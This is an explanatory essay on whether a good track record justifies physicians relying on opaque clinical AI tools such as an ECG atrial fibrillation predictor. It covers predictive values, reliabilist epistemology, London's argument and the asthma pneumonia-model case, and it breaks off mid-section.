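# Can a Good Track Record Justify Relying on Opaque Medical AI, and Is Its Output Like a Laboratory Test?

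## What is an opaque clinical tool, and what does relying on one involve?

Clinical AI tools are programs that take data about a patient, such as a scan or a blood result, and return a finding, a risk estimate or advice. Many of the most accurate ones are opaque, or "black boxes", meaning that people cannot follow how they get from input to output, even with access to the code and all the program's internal numbers. Physicians and philosophers disagree about whether a good track record, meaning measured results on past cases whose right answer later became known, is enough to justify relying on such a tool.

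Tempus ECG-AF, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in June 2024, is an example of an opaque clinical tool. It analyses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a routine recording of the heart's electrical activity, for signs that the patient will develop atrial fibrillation within a year. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke and often causes no symptoms. According to Innolitics' *Tempus ECG-AF* (2024), a consultancy's copy of the clearance documents, the software computes a score from the recording and the patient's age and sex, then compares it with a preset threshold. The physician receives either "increased risk" or "no increased risk", without reasons. *Multi-Center Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECG Model* (Pfeifer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared these labels with what later happened to 4,017 patients aged 65 or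 over, and the label was right for 88% of them.

Suppose a 70-year-old's recording comes back marked "increased risk". May the physician use that result in reaching a judgement? Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names two answers. On the Validation View, a physician is justified in using the output once the tool has met the standards of safety and reliability that medicine applies to drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, the physician is justified only if given an explanation of why the tool produced this output. The two views conflict over a validated tool that comes without explanations, though both could be false if explanations are unnecessary and the usual validation is too weak. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34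 publications and found neither a consensus on this question nor a trend towards one.

### How a model learns, and why people cannot follow the result

Most tools of this kind come from supervised learning, in which an algorithm extracts a rule from past cases labeled with the right answer. For a tool that predicts atrial fibrillation, each case would be a recording labeled with whether the condition followed. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the procedure for neural networks. A network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a function that acts as a threshold.

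The weights start at arbitrary values, so the first predictions are useless. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is. A common choice is the squared loss, (y − f(x))², where x is the input, y the true label and f(x) the network's prediction. The learning algorithm shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average loss over the training cases, and repeats this many times. The developers then try the network on a test set of cases they held back from training. If it does badly, they change the settings and start again.

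The procedure that produces such a model is well understood. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course often have to program its central step themselves. The resulting model is hard to interpret because no step of the procedure requires the numbers in the middle of the network to stand for anything a cardiologist could name, and a diagnostic model often has millions of them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) uses the term "inference opacity" for the case where experts who inspect a model cannot say why an input led to an output. The paper attributes this opacity to the model's size, since nobody can hold that many parameters in short-term memory.

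Training opacity is a separate problem: experts cannot explain how the training cases produced the model's particular weights. Learning algorithms are very sensitive to small changes in the data, even to the order of the cases, and Stein and Raidl argue that full access to the learning process does not remove the difficulty. But a physician looking at one result lacks an explanation of why this patient got this label, and a complete log of the training run would not include that explanation.

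Commercial secrecy is a different kind of opacity, because a manufacturer could end it by publishing the model's weights. Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), distinguished opacity that companies or states intend from opacity that comes from a lack of technical skill and opacity that arises from machine learning itself. Publishing the weights would remove the secrecy, but it would do little to help physicians or even experts understand how the model works. Because the remaining opacity affects experts too, *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls it "standard" and separates it from the shallow kind, which affects only users and the people whose data a system processes. A product can have both commercial secrecy and standard opacity. The clearance summary that the FDA (2025) released for Tempus ECG-Low EF, a sister tool that looks for hearts that pump too weakly, lists its algorithm and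 software as proprietary.

*Ethics of AI in Radiology* (Goisauf and Cano Abadía, 2022), a review of 56 papers, describes another sense of "opaque". Explanatory opacity occurs when a system finds a pattern that current medical knowledge cannot explain. This could happen even with a model simple enough to work through by hand.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

An interpretable model is one that a person can follow from input to output. Cardiologists use one called CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which estimates stroke risk by adding up points for age, sex and conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. A physician can do the sum on paper and see which points put the patient above a threshold. A decision tree, which is a chain of if-then questions, is also easy to follow when it has five questions, but following one with fifty thousand is practically impossible, so a model's type does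 not guarantee that it is interpretable.

A post hoc explanation leaves the opaque model unchanged and uses a second method to approximate how it works. Hatherley and colleagues describe the common kinds, including saliency maps, which mark the areas of an image that most influenced the output. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes the difference between the model's prediction for a patient and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the input features. A physician might learn that age added four percentage points to the predicted risk and heart rate subtracted one.

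In a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Hatherley and colleagues accept that these explanations are only approximate but still defend them. Whether people demand a post hoc explanation or an interpretable model matters for the dispute, because Holm's Explanation View requires only a post hoc explanation. Anyone who insists on an interpretable model therefore holds a stricter position than the one Holm defends.

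### What "right in most past cases" means

The ECG tool's 88% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Only 240 of the 4,017 patients developed atrial fibrillation, so a rule that labelled everybody "no increased risk" would have been right for 94% of them. Of the 391 patients the tool flagged, 74 (about 19%) developed the condition. Matsuo, Sobue and colleagues (2026), in *AI-ECG Risk Stratification for Atrial Fibrillation*, found the same pattern with another commercial ECG device, which is used to detect existing atrial fibrillation. At one Japanese hospital, the device was right for 80.1% of patients, but only 23.1% of those it marked positive had the condition.

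These tools may still be useful. Flagged patients in the study by Pfeifer and colleagues had about three times the average risk. But overall accuracy combines things a physician needs to know separately. The table gives invented results for the same tool in a hospital clinic, where 10% of patients have the disease, and in a screening programme, where 1% do.

| | Clinic: disease | Clinic: no disease | Screening: disease | Screening: no disease |
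|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked positive | 80 | 90 | 8 | 99 |
| Marked negative | 20 | 810 | 2 | 891 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 10 | 990 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool marks positive, here 80% in both settings. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it marks negative, here 90% in both. A physician looking at a positive result also needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of positives who have the disease. In the clinic that is 80 out of 170, or 47%. In the screening programme it is 8 out of 107, or 7%. The tool is the same, but the programme has far more healthy people for each sick one, and the tool wrongly marks a tenth of healthy people positive. The negative predictive value, the share of negatives who are free of the disease, rises from 97.6% in the clinic to 99.8% in the programme.

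The general rule follows from counting the two kinds of positive, with prevalence standing for the share of patients who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Likelihood ratios put the same information in a form that suits a single patient, by measuring how far a result should move the probability of disease. The FDA summary for Tempus ECG-Low EF reports a sensitivity of 86%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 38%, which together imply that roughly 11% of the patients in the study had the condition. In a group where only 2% had it, the formula gives a positive predictive value of about 9%, assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they might not.

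A tool that outputs a probability is well calibrated if, among patients it gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 turn out to have the disease. If the invented tool printed "47%" beside every positive result, that figure would be correct on average in the clinic but would overstate the risk about sixfold in the screening programme. Tempus ECG-AF does not show the physician a probability. The clearance documents describe its internal score as "uncalibrated", and the physician sees only whether the score is above or below the threshold, so a patient barely above it gets the same result as a patient far above it.

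### Reliance, trust, deference and integration

Relying on a tool means acting on the expectation that its output is right often enough for the purpose. Trust in the richer sense also involves motives. A patient who trusts a physician counts on the physician's goodwill and may feel betrayed if it was missing. Holm points out that an AI system cannot have the right motives, so it can be reliable without being trustworthy in this sense. The people who built it can have such motives. Goisauf and Cano Abadía were surprised at how often papers invoked trust and how little they analysed it. Holm says that people who ask whether physicians should trust a validated tool are usually asking whether physicians are justified in using its output.

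Physicians can use the tool's output in two ways. Deference means adopting the output in place of one's own judgement, while integration means weighing it with the other evidence about the patient to reach one judgement. A physician who deferred to the ECG tool would order a portable heart monitor for every flagged patient and for nobody else. A physician who integrated the result would also consider, for example, that the patient has had palpitations, or that two weeks of monitoring last month found nothing. According to the tool's labelling, physicians should integrate its results, interpreting them "in conjunction with other diagnostic information" and not making them the sole basis for a diagnosis.

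Under the FDA guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), US law does not regulate some software as a medical device. One condition is that the software's makers intend clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation. Software that analyses ECG signals cannot qualify, even if it gives clear explanations, because a separate condition excludes software that processes such signals.

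Blackman and Veerapen complain that many arguments for compulsory explanations treat using AI as if it meant using AI alone. The complaint is fair, but deference and integration can overlap. A physician who accepts "about 19%" because of the tool's track record, and then weighs it against the patient's palpitations, has deferred about the number and integrated it into the decision. It is not obvious that the physician can weigh the two properly without knowing what the 19% is based on, because the palpitations may add nothing to what the tool has already picked up from the recording.

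### Four kinds of output

How much a tool's opacity matters depends on what the tool returns. Some tools return a measurement, such as the width of a nodule on a scan. The nodule has a width regardless of how well the software works, and someone can measure it another way and compare the results.

A disease probability is harder to check. AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction* describes software that uses a screening mammogram to compute a woman's percentage risk of breast cancer over the next five years. No second instrument can confirm that percentage for one woman, and she will either develop cancer or not, so checking the percentages requires outcomes from many women. Tempus ECG-AF is the same kind of tool, although it reports a category instead of a number.

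A diagnosis, such as "malignant" for a skin lesion, goes further than a measurement because it gives the conclusion that the physician would otherwise draw from several findings. Physicians may therefore be more inclined to defer to it. Some products fall between the two. Tempus ECG-Low EF returns "Low LVEF Detected", which reads like a diagnosis (LVEF is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat). According to its labelling, however, the result is not a diagnosis, and a typical next step is an ultrasound of the heart.

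Treatment recommendations involve the patient's values. Holm takes an example from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, in which an opaque system ranks the options for a woman with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. The ranking depends partly on forecasts, and a track record can show how often such forecasts came true. It also depends on how much a longer life should count against the loss of her breasts and the side effects. Another patient with the same tumour and forecasts could reasonably choose differently, so a track record can't establish that the top-ranked option is right for this woman.

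## Can a record of correct results justify reliance?

A track record can do more to justify relying on a measurement, a risk estimate or a diagnosis, because the right answer does not depend on what the patient values. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that careful testing matters more than explanation in diagnosis and prediction. In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) argues that physicians should avoid most uses of opaque tools, and considers London's comparison with drugs whose mechanisms are unexplained the best objection to that view.

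### London's argument

People expect experts to explain their decisions, but London thinks this expectation suits some fields better than others. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge needs a certain kind of steel, because engineers know most of the factors that determine whether a bridge stands and can calculate their effects. Physicians rarely have this kind of knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of prescribing lithium as a mood stabilizer, they were still unsure why it helps. So medicine already accepts some treatments because of their results.

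London's second premise is that theories about how treatments work have often misled physicians. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because those taking the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and half of those that reach the last phase of testing fail there.

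Physicians' judgement is also hard to inspect. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in the trials, the physician adjusts from experience, often without being able to say why. An equally qualified colleague might adjust differently. A hospital that rejects an opaque tool may therefore rely instead on opaque human judgement, whose accuracy is harder to measure.

The last premise is that choosing a less accurate tool harms patients. Suppose an opaque tool detects 90% of cancers and an interpretable one detects 85%, with the same rate of false alarms. Among 1,000 people with cancer, the interpretable tool misses 50 more. London thinks anyone who prefers the interpretable tool owes those patients evidence of a benefit that makes up for the missed cancers.

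London concludes that there should be no general requirement for medical AI to be explainable. Regulators should instead limit each tool to the specific tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate. London asks for much more than a count of past successes. The tests should cover several varied datasets and include prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time and compare the tool with usual care on outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals should keep checking the tool after they install it.

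London applies the same rule to a case in which a neural network ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. Critics conclude that people must be able to see what a model has learned. London replies that the network was right about the risk of death under usual care, and would mislead only someone who used it to decide who needed that care. The reply is sound, but the rule protects patients only if somebody notices that predicting risk under usual care is different from deciding who needs that care.

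The premises vary in strength. The one about lost accuracy applies only where the opaque tool is more accurate. The history of failed theories shows that an untested theory is a poor guide, but it leaves open whether a tested tool deserves more confidence when it also has a sound theory behind it. London can grant that it does, since the argument is only against a general requirement. *Coming to Terms with the Black Box Problem*, a direct reply to London, questions whether statistical validation is enough to justify using a system. It adds accountability as a requirement, because accountability helps preserve the trust between patients and physicians that medicine depends on.

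### Is an opaque tool like lithium?

Chan replies to London that a psychiatrist who prescribes lithium understands the decision even without understanding how the drug works. The psychiatrist knows that the patient has an unstable mood, and can look up the ages of the people in the trials and how many of them improved. A physician who follows an opaque AI's treatment recommendation may see a predicted chance of success, but does not know which facts about the patient weighed heavily in it. Learning that the patient's age was one of the inputs would not help much, since the model might have given it almost no weight.

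A defender of the AI could answer that the physician can look up trials of whatever treatment it recommends. Chan accepts this use of the AI as a "co-pilot" and compares it to a spellchecker, which flags possible mistakes for the writer to confirm. Chan also permits opaque tools for patients so ill that they have little to lose. Chan rejects uses where the physician can't confirm the recommendation, for example because the AI has combined many sources of data to suggest a drug that nobody has tested for the patient's illness. Chan acknowledges that this ability to go beyond published trials is a large part of such systems' appeal.

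The reply works well against an untested treatment recommendation but less well against a tool such as Tempus ECG-AF. A physician who sees "increased risk" can know that the patients in the study by Pfeifer and colleagues were 65 or over, and that about 19% of those flagged went on to develop atrial fibrillation. Chan's psychiatrist has the same sorts of facts about lithium. The physician does not know how the recording led to the label, but the psychiatrist does not know how lithium steadies mood either, and Chan does not object to that. To reject the ECG label, Chan has to rely on a separate argument, that good care includes being able to explain a diagnosis to the patient.

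A better reason to doubt the comparison is that lithium's trials measured whether patients got better, while the ECG study measured whether the labels matched what happened later. A tool can label patients correctly without benefiting them, for instance if early treatment does not help the people it finds. The prospective trials London demands would address this problem, but an accuracy study alone does not meet that demand. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, add that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data.

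### Process reliabilism and its computational version

London's argument draws on the history of medicine. A more general argument comes from process reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman put forward in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A person who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing that it is there, even without knowing how eyes and brains work. Someone who correctly guesses what is in a closed box is not justified, because such guesses are usually wrong.

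Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, quote Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's cup will be good too, while a good cup from an unreliable machine was just luck. Their statement of the theory amounts to a conditional, in which S is a person, p a proposition and m a reliable process:

if m leads S to believe p, then S is justified in believing p.

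A reliable process only has to produce mostly true beliefs, so it can make occasional errors. But reliability is a tendency, and a track record is only evidence of it. A tool that has made no mistakes in 300 cases could still have an error rate of about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and the rate could be far higher for patients unlike those 300.

Durán and Formanek asked when scientists may believe the results of computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. They call their answer computational reliabilism. They keep Goldman's conditional, but m is now a reliable simulation and p a claim about its results. Since nobody can follow every step, they look outside the calculation for evidence that the simulation is reliable, and they name four sources.

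One source is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with real-world observations. Another is robustness analysis, which tests whether models built in different ways agree. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that divided the population into areas linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the second gave a figure 5% to 10% higher for the share of people affected. A third source is the past successes and failures of the techniques used to build the program. The last is the knowledge of the experts who choose its assumptions and judge whether its results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak by itself and verification and validation stronger, but they have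 no way to measure how much each source adds.

A medical tool's track record is a form of validation, so it is only part of one source on their list. The "history" on that list mainly concerns the tool's techniques, which may have worked in many earlier programs before anyone used them in this tool.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because a reliable algorithm produced it. They call the four sources "reliability indicators" and pay most attention to expert knowledge. They argue that medicine depends heavily on experts and that a system can be more reliable in one hospital than in another.

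Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot replace these reliability indicators. If a second program produces a heat map to show how an opaque classifier recognises skin cancer, the physician needs a reason to believe that the heat map represents the classifier correctly. If the second program is also opaque, the physician faces the same problem again. This shows that an explanation method needs testing before anyone relies on it, but a tested method might still be useful, and Durán and Jongsma themselves suggest transparency as an additional indicator.

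### Why accuracy is only one indicator

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the indicators into three types. The first, technical performance, includes accuracy, error rates, data handling and code quality. The second, computer-based scientific practice, concerns whether the algorithm draws on accepted concepts and theories and on the knowledge of suitable experts. The third, which Durán calls the social construction of reliability, includes debate, replication and further testing by the wider scientific community. Durán states that reliability is not merely a matter of track record.

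Durán's main example is a face classifier. The computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photos. About 1,120 showed people without a criminal conviction, and the rest showed people who had a conviction or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, which is the chance that it correctly ranks a random pair of photos, one from each group. Durán treats this score as being right about 95% of the time, which is not quite the same. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had probably found some real difference between the two sets of photos.

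Durán denies that this justifies believing that a person is a criminal. Crime is a legal and social category, and the network has no connection with criminal psychology, research on the causes of crime or the law. But someone who thinks only track records matter could agree with Durán for a different reason. A difference between two collections of photos need not be a difference between criminals and everyone else, and Durán too wonders whether the accuracy would hold for a larger and more varied set of faces. On this view, Wu and Zhang had a poor record for the task they claimed to perform, and the example does not show that a good record would be insufficient.

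The difference between the two positions would be clearer if the network stayed 95% accurate on new faces from many countries. It would then produce true outputs most of the time, which is how Durán defines a reliable algorithm. But Durán also requires developers to have built and maintained the algorithm using varied indicators, and this one would still have no support from science, so it would meet the first part of the definition but not the second. This matters in medicine when a tool detects a real sign of disease that current knowledge cannot explain. London would accept such a tool after good trials. Durán could accept it too, but only because the trials and the debate around them would connect the finding to the rest of medical knowledge.

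Durán's example of that process is the arthritis drug baricitinib. Researchers identified it as a possible treatment for COVID-19 using a company's AI system, BenevolentAI, which linked data on genes, diseases and drugs. Other scientists objected that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses, especially in patients with impaired immune systems. The researchers accepted limits on its use, and according to Durán, further laboratory tests supported their original belief.

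None of these authors argues that a good track record is enough to justify reliance. London requires well-designed tests of the tool on a particular task, and the computational reliabilists want evidence about how people built the tool and how it fits with other knowledge. That additional evidence is useful even to someone who cares only about accuracy. If two tools have identical results on the same 500 patients, but only one team documented its data, we have more reason to expect that team's tool to keep getting such results.

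### Which process has the good record?

The generality problem, which the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in the 1990s, is a long-standing objection to reliabilism. People can describe the process that produces any belief more broadly or more narrowly, and the success rate can differ greatly depending on the description. Reliabilism does not specify which description to use.

The invented tool in the table above shows how large the differences can be. Across the clinic and the screening programme combined, 89% of the tool's outputs are correct, but only 32% of its positive outputs are. In the screening programme alone, 7% of positive outputs are correct. A positive result for a woman in the programme fits all three descriptions, so a physician who believes that she has the disease is using a reliable process on the broadest description and a very unreliable one on the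 narrowest.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises a similar difficulty for the proposal that, when a physician and an AI disagree, the more reliable one should prevail. Which one is more reliable can depend on how narrowly the cases are defined. For example, a tool might be more accurate than a radiologist across all chest scans but less accurate on scans of patients who have had lung surgery.

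Reliabilists can reply that the right description is the narrowest one that makes a difference to the success rate. It should include the fact that the woman is in a screening programme, because that changes the rate from 32% to 7%, but not the day of the week, which makes no difference. This seems right, and it means that the tool's record justifies the physician in believing that she has about a 7% chance of having the disease, not that she has it.

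Narrowing the group to patients who resemble the one being treated soon leaves little evidence. The 19% figure for Tempus ECG-AF comes from 391 flagged patients, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 23%. If only 20 of them had resembled the patient in some important respect, and 4 of the 20 had developed the condition, the estimate would be 20%, but the interval would run from about 6% to 44%. Physicians face the same trade-off when they decide which drug trial applies to an unusual patient, so the problem isn't specific to AI or reliabilism. Still, a physician may learn little about a particular patient from a record that is excellent on average.

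It is also unclear whether the process ends with the tool or includes the people who check its output. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) objects that computational reliabilists cannot simply bypass a model's opacity, because scientists who want to use the model in rigorous work need to know how and why it fails. The paper describes how scientists use their existing knowledge of a subject to filter or qualify a model's outputs. With these checks, the workflow can be more reliable than the model alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) similarly treats complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone, as another indicator of reliability. If the relevant process is a physician working with a tool, researchers have to measure the results of the two together rather than those of the tool alone.

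### The reliable clairvoyant

The philosopher Laurence BonJour published a different objection in 1980. He imagined a man named Norman who has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against the existence of such powers. One day Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the US president is in New York. Process reliabilism seems to imply that this belief is justified. BonJour thought it was irrational, since from Norman's own point of view it might as well be a hunch.

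A medical Norman would be a physician whose hospital has installed a risk tool that came with no documentation. The tool happens to be excellent, and the physician believes its first output. Most people would think the physician had been careless and lucky.

Goldman replied that Norman ignores reasons for doubt. Norman should have realised that if he had such a power, he would probably have seen some sign of it before, and this undermines his belief. The same reply applies to the physician, who ought to know that software can be badly wrong and that this program came without test results. Other reliabilists accept that Norman's belief is justified. They point out that small children are justified in believing what they see, though they could offer no evidence that eyesight is reliable.

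Durán and Formanek agree with Goldman that a scientist can be justified in believing a simulation's result without first proving that the simulation is reliable. But if the scientist claims that a method of checking the simulation is reliable, they require reasons for that claim. Without this requirement, they argue, the theory could not explain why scientists take such trouble over these checks. The drawback is that each reason may need a further reason, and they admit that they can't say where the chain ends.

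None of this counts against a physician who has read a sound validation study and so, unlike Norman, has evidence that the tool is reliable. But it does suggest that reliabilism matters less to the case for opaque tools than its defenders imply. People who reject reliabilism and think that a justified belief always requires reasons can still accept a published record as a reason, as long as the physician knows about it.

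### Using a tool to certify itself

Jonathan Vogel illustrated a further problem with the example of a driver who never checks whether a fuel gauge works. The driver reads "full" on the gauge and believes that the tank is full. The driver then notes that the gauge was right, does the same every day for a month, and concludes from thirty successes that the gauge is reliable. If the gauge is reliable, each of the driver's beliefs about the tank comes from a reliable process, so the conclusion seems justified under simple reliabilism, even though the driver has never tested the gauge.

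Reliabilists can answer that the driver's way of testing gauges is unreliable, because it would also give a broken gauge a perfect score. By the same reasoning, a check should count toward a medical tool's track record only if the tool could have failed it. Comparing a risk label with a later diagnosis meets this condition if the physicians who made the diagnosis did not rely on the label. If they did, some of the tool's mistakes would count as successes.

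Durán similarly argues that Wu and Zhang cannot justify the face classifier's outputs by pointing to the internal functions that produced them, because that would be circular.

Some circularity remains even with independent diagnoses. The later diagnosis relies on other instruments, whose makers checked them against still others, and nobody can check the whole set without relying on some of them. The same is true of thermometers and blood tests, so this is no reason to be stricter with AI.

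### From a justified belief to a justified treatment

Even if all these objections fail, a physician who is justified in believing a tool's output may not be justified in acting on it. Durán and Jongsma insist on this themselves, using the example of an algorithm that detects an increased risk that a premature baby will develop late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection. Physicians who accept this result and the data behind it can still disagree about what is safest. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected.

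A little arithmetic shows where they differ. Let p be the probability of infection, B the benefit of early antibiotics to a baby who would become infected, and H the harm of antibiotics to a baby who would not. Treating at once is better on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as:

p > H ÷ (H + B)

Suppose the algorithm estimates the baby's risk at 20%. A physician who thinks the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm should treat at any risk above 10%, and so would treat this baby. A physician who thinks the benefit is only three times the harm should treat only above 25%, and so would wait. A better track record would make the 20% estimate more certain, but the two physicians would still disagree about whether to treat.

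The example also complicates Durán and Jongsma's claim that a justified belief is necessary for justified action. The physician who gives antibiotics acts without believing that the baby will develop sepsis, since on these numbers four out of five such babies will not. The physician does need a justified belief about the size of the risk, which is a good reason to care whether a tool's probabilities are well calibrated.

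A physician also has to weigh the patient's values, as in the breast cancer example Holm discusses. Holm nevertheless allows that a system's validated accuracy may sometimes justify physicians in deferring to it. On Holm's account, the demand for an explanation arises when physician and patient have to decide together.

In a *Journal of Medical Ethics* commentary on Durán and Jongsma's paper, Véliz and colleagues agree that belief and action need separate justifications, but doubt that the two are always easy to keep apart. A diagnostic algorithm may contain assumptions about what counts as a healthy or normal body. An opaque system that recommends chemotherapy may reflect someone's view of how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life, and neither the physician nor the patient can find out whether it does. Véliz and colleagues also point out that overtreatment is hard to see, because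 if a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have caused trouble, the patient recovers and the case looks like a success. They think that only randomised trials, not Durán and Jongsma's reliability indicators, can reveal overtreatment.

That last claim seems too strong, since a computational reliabilist could count a randomised trial as an indicator. But the example does show a weakness in ordinary track records, which can include many correct diagnoses of tumours that did not need treatment.

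The commentary also notes that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent in presenting computational reliabilism as not requiring transparency, yet at one point calling transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable. In *Transparent AI*, Mishra (2021) also reads them as saying that efforts to make models more transparent are necessary but not enough.

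In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) describe their theory as a genuine alternative to transparency that does not require anyone to examine the algorithm's inner workings. They do not explain the sentence that appeared to require this. They stress that their list of indicators is open to additions, and accept a suggestion from another commentator, Thomas Grote, that it could include measures of a system's uncertainty. They also agree that how much weight an opaque tool should have in treatment decisions is still an open question.

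Durán and Jongsma are more definite about what physicians need to know. They say physicians should be able to judge whether an output is reasonable, understand the input data and their quality, and notice when their own skills are declining. They agree with Lang, in *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, that it would be too much to expect physicians to become programmers as well. Meeting these requirements would help a physician catch a blurred scan or an absurd dose, but not a value judgement hidden in a plausible recommendation. Durán and Jongsma do not answer that part of the criticism.

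## What could interpretability give that a good record cannot?

By looking at how a model works, people hope to find value judgements hidden in plausible recommendations, catch errors that testing misses, help physicians judge whether an output fits the patient, and give patients reasons for a recommendation. Someone could accept one of these arguments for interpretability and reject the others.

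Blackman and Veerapen found no consensus among 34 publications from 25 journals over six years. They describe two camps. One follows London in putting accuracy first, and the other follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who proposed adding explicability to the four usual principles of medical ethics: autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. The review included only papers that argued for a position, so it does not measure what practising physicians think. Blackman and Veerapen conclude that no argument so far makes explanations necessary when a clinician makes the decision, but they think fairness and patients' rights rule out opaque systems that decide alone.

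### Finding faults that accuracy tests miss

The pneumonia network that London discusses came from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) why the project never used its most accurate model, the neural network. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the network ranked the pair correctly 86% of the time on one dataset, compared with 77% for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted risk factors.

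The team found the asthma fault through a rule-based model they had also trained, not by studying the network. One of the rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, and they reasoned that the network must have picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else was wrong with it. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, in which they could change the asthma weight by hand.

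Caruana and colleagues later went back to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a more accurate model that people could still read. It computes a sum:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for a few pairs of features

Each f is a curve that a person can see on a graph. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and so did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the researchers think the old network had probably learned the chest pain pattern as well. They had missed it because the rule-based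 model had no rule about chest pain.

More outcome data of the same kind would not have exposed the fault. The test patients came from the same dataset as the training patients and had received similar care, so those with asthma rarely died. A model that rated them as low risk would have been right about them, and a longer track record would only have made it look safer.

London's remedy, which Blackman and Veerapen quote, is more detailed data. If the records showed who had gone to intensive care, even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous without it. That could work only if the records included enough asthma patients who had gone without intensive care. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to collect cleaner data. A prospective trial might also have revealed the fault, though possibly only after sending asthma patients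 home had harmed them.

Reading a model therefore exposed a fault that would have raised its score on an ordinary accuracy test. This seems to be the best argument for interpretability, but it does not show that the tool in use has to be interpretable, because the model people read in the 1990s was not the network they were worried about. A hospital could use an opaque tool and train a readable model on the same data to look for problems, although the chest pain pattern shows that this check can miss some.

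People can also test an opaque model from outside, for example by changing "asthma" from yes to no in a patient's record and seeing whether the predicted risk goes up. But they have to think of testing asthma first, whereas anyone who goes through all 56 terms of the readable pneumonia model will come across it.

The reader also has to be able to recognise a fault in what the model shows. The graph for age shows the risk jumping at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might have to do with retirement, and that the second might reflect how physicians treat the very old or be an artefact of the model, but they could not tell from the graph whether these explanations were right.

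Whether a pattern is a fault also depends on what people use the model for. Caruana (2022) says in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the uncorrected pneumonia model is good for health insurers to use but needs repair before it guides treatment. London says much the same, but the two disagree about whether people need to read the model to notice the problem in time.

This works best when the inputs have names. Tempus ECG-AF uses a person's age and sex, but the rest of its input is an electrical trace, which has no named term like asthma to inspect.

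### Judging whether an output fits the patient

A readable model can also help with a single patient. The pneumonia model's score converts into a probability of death:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

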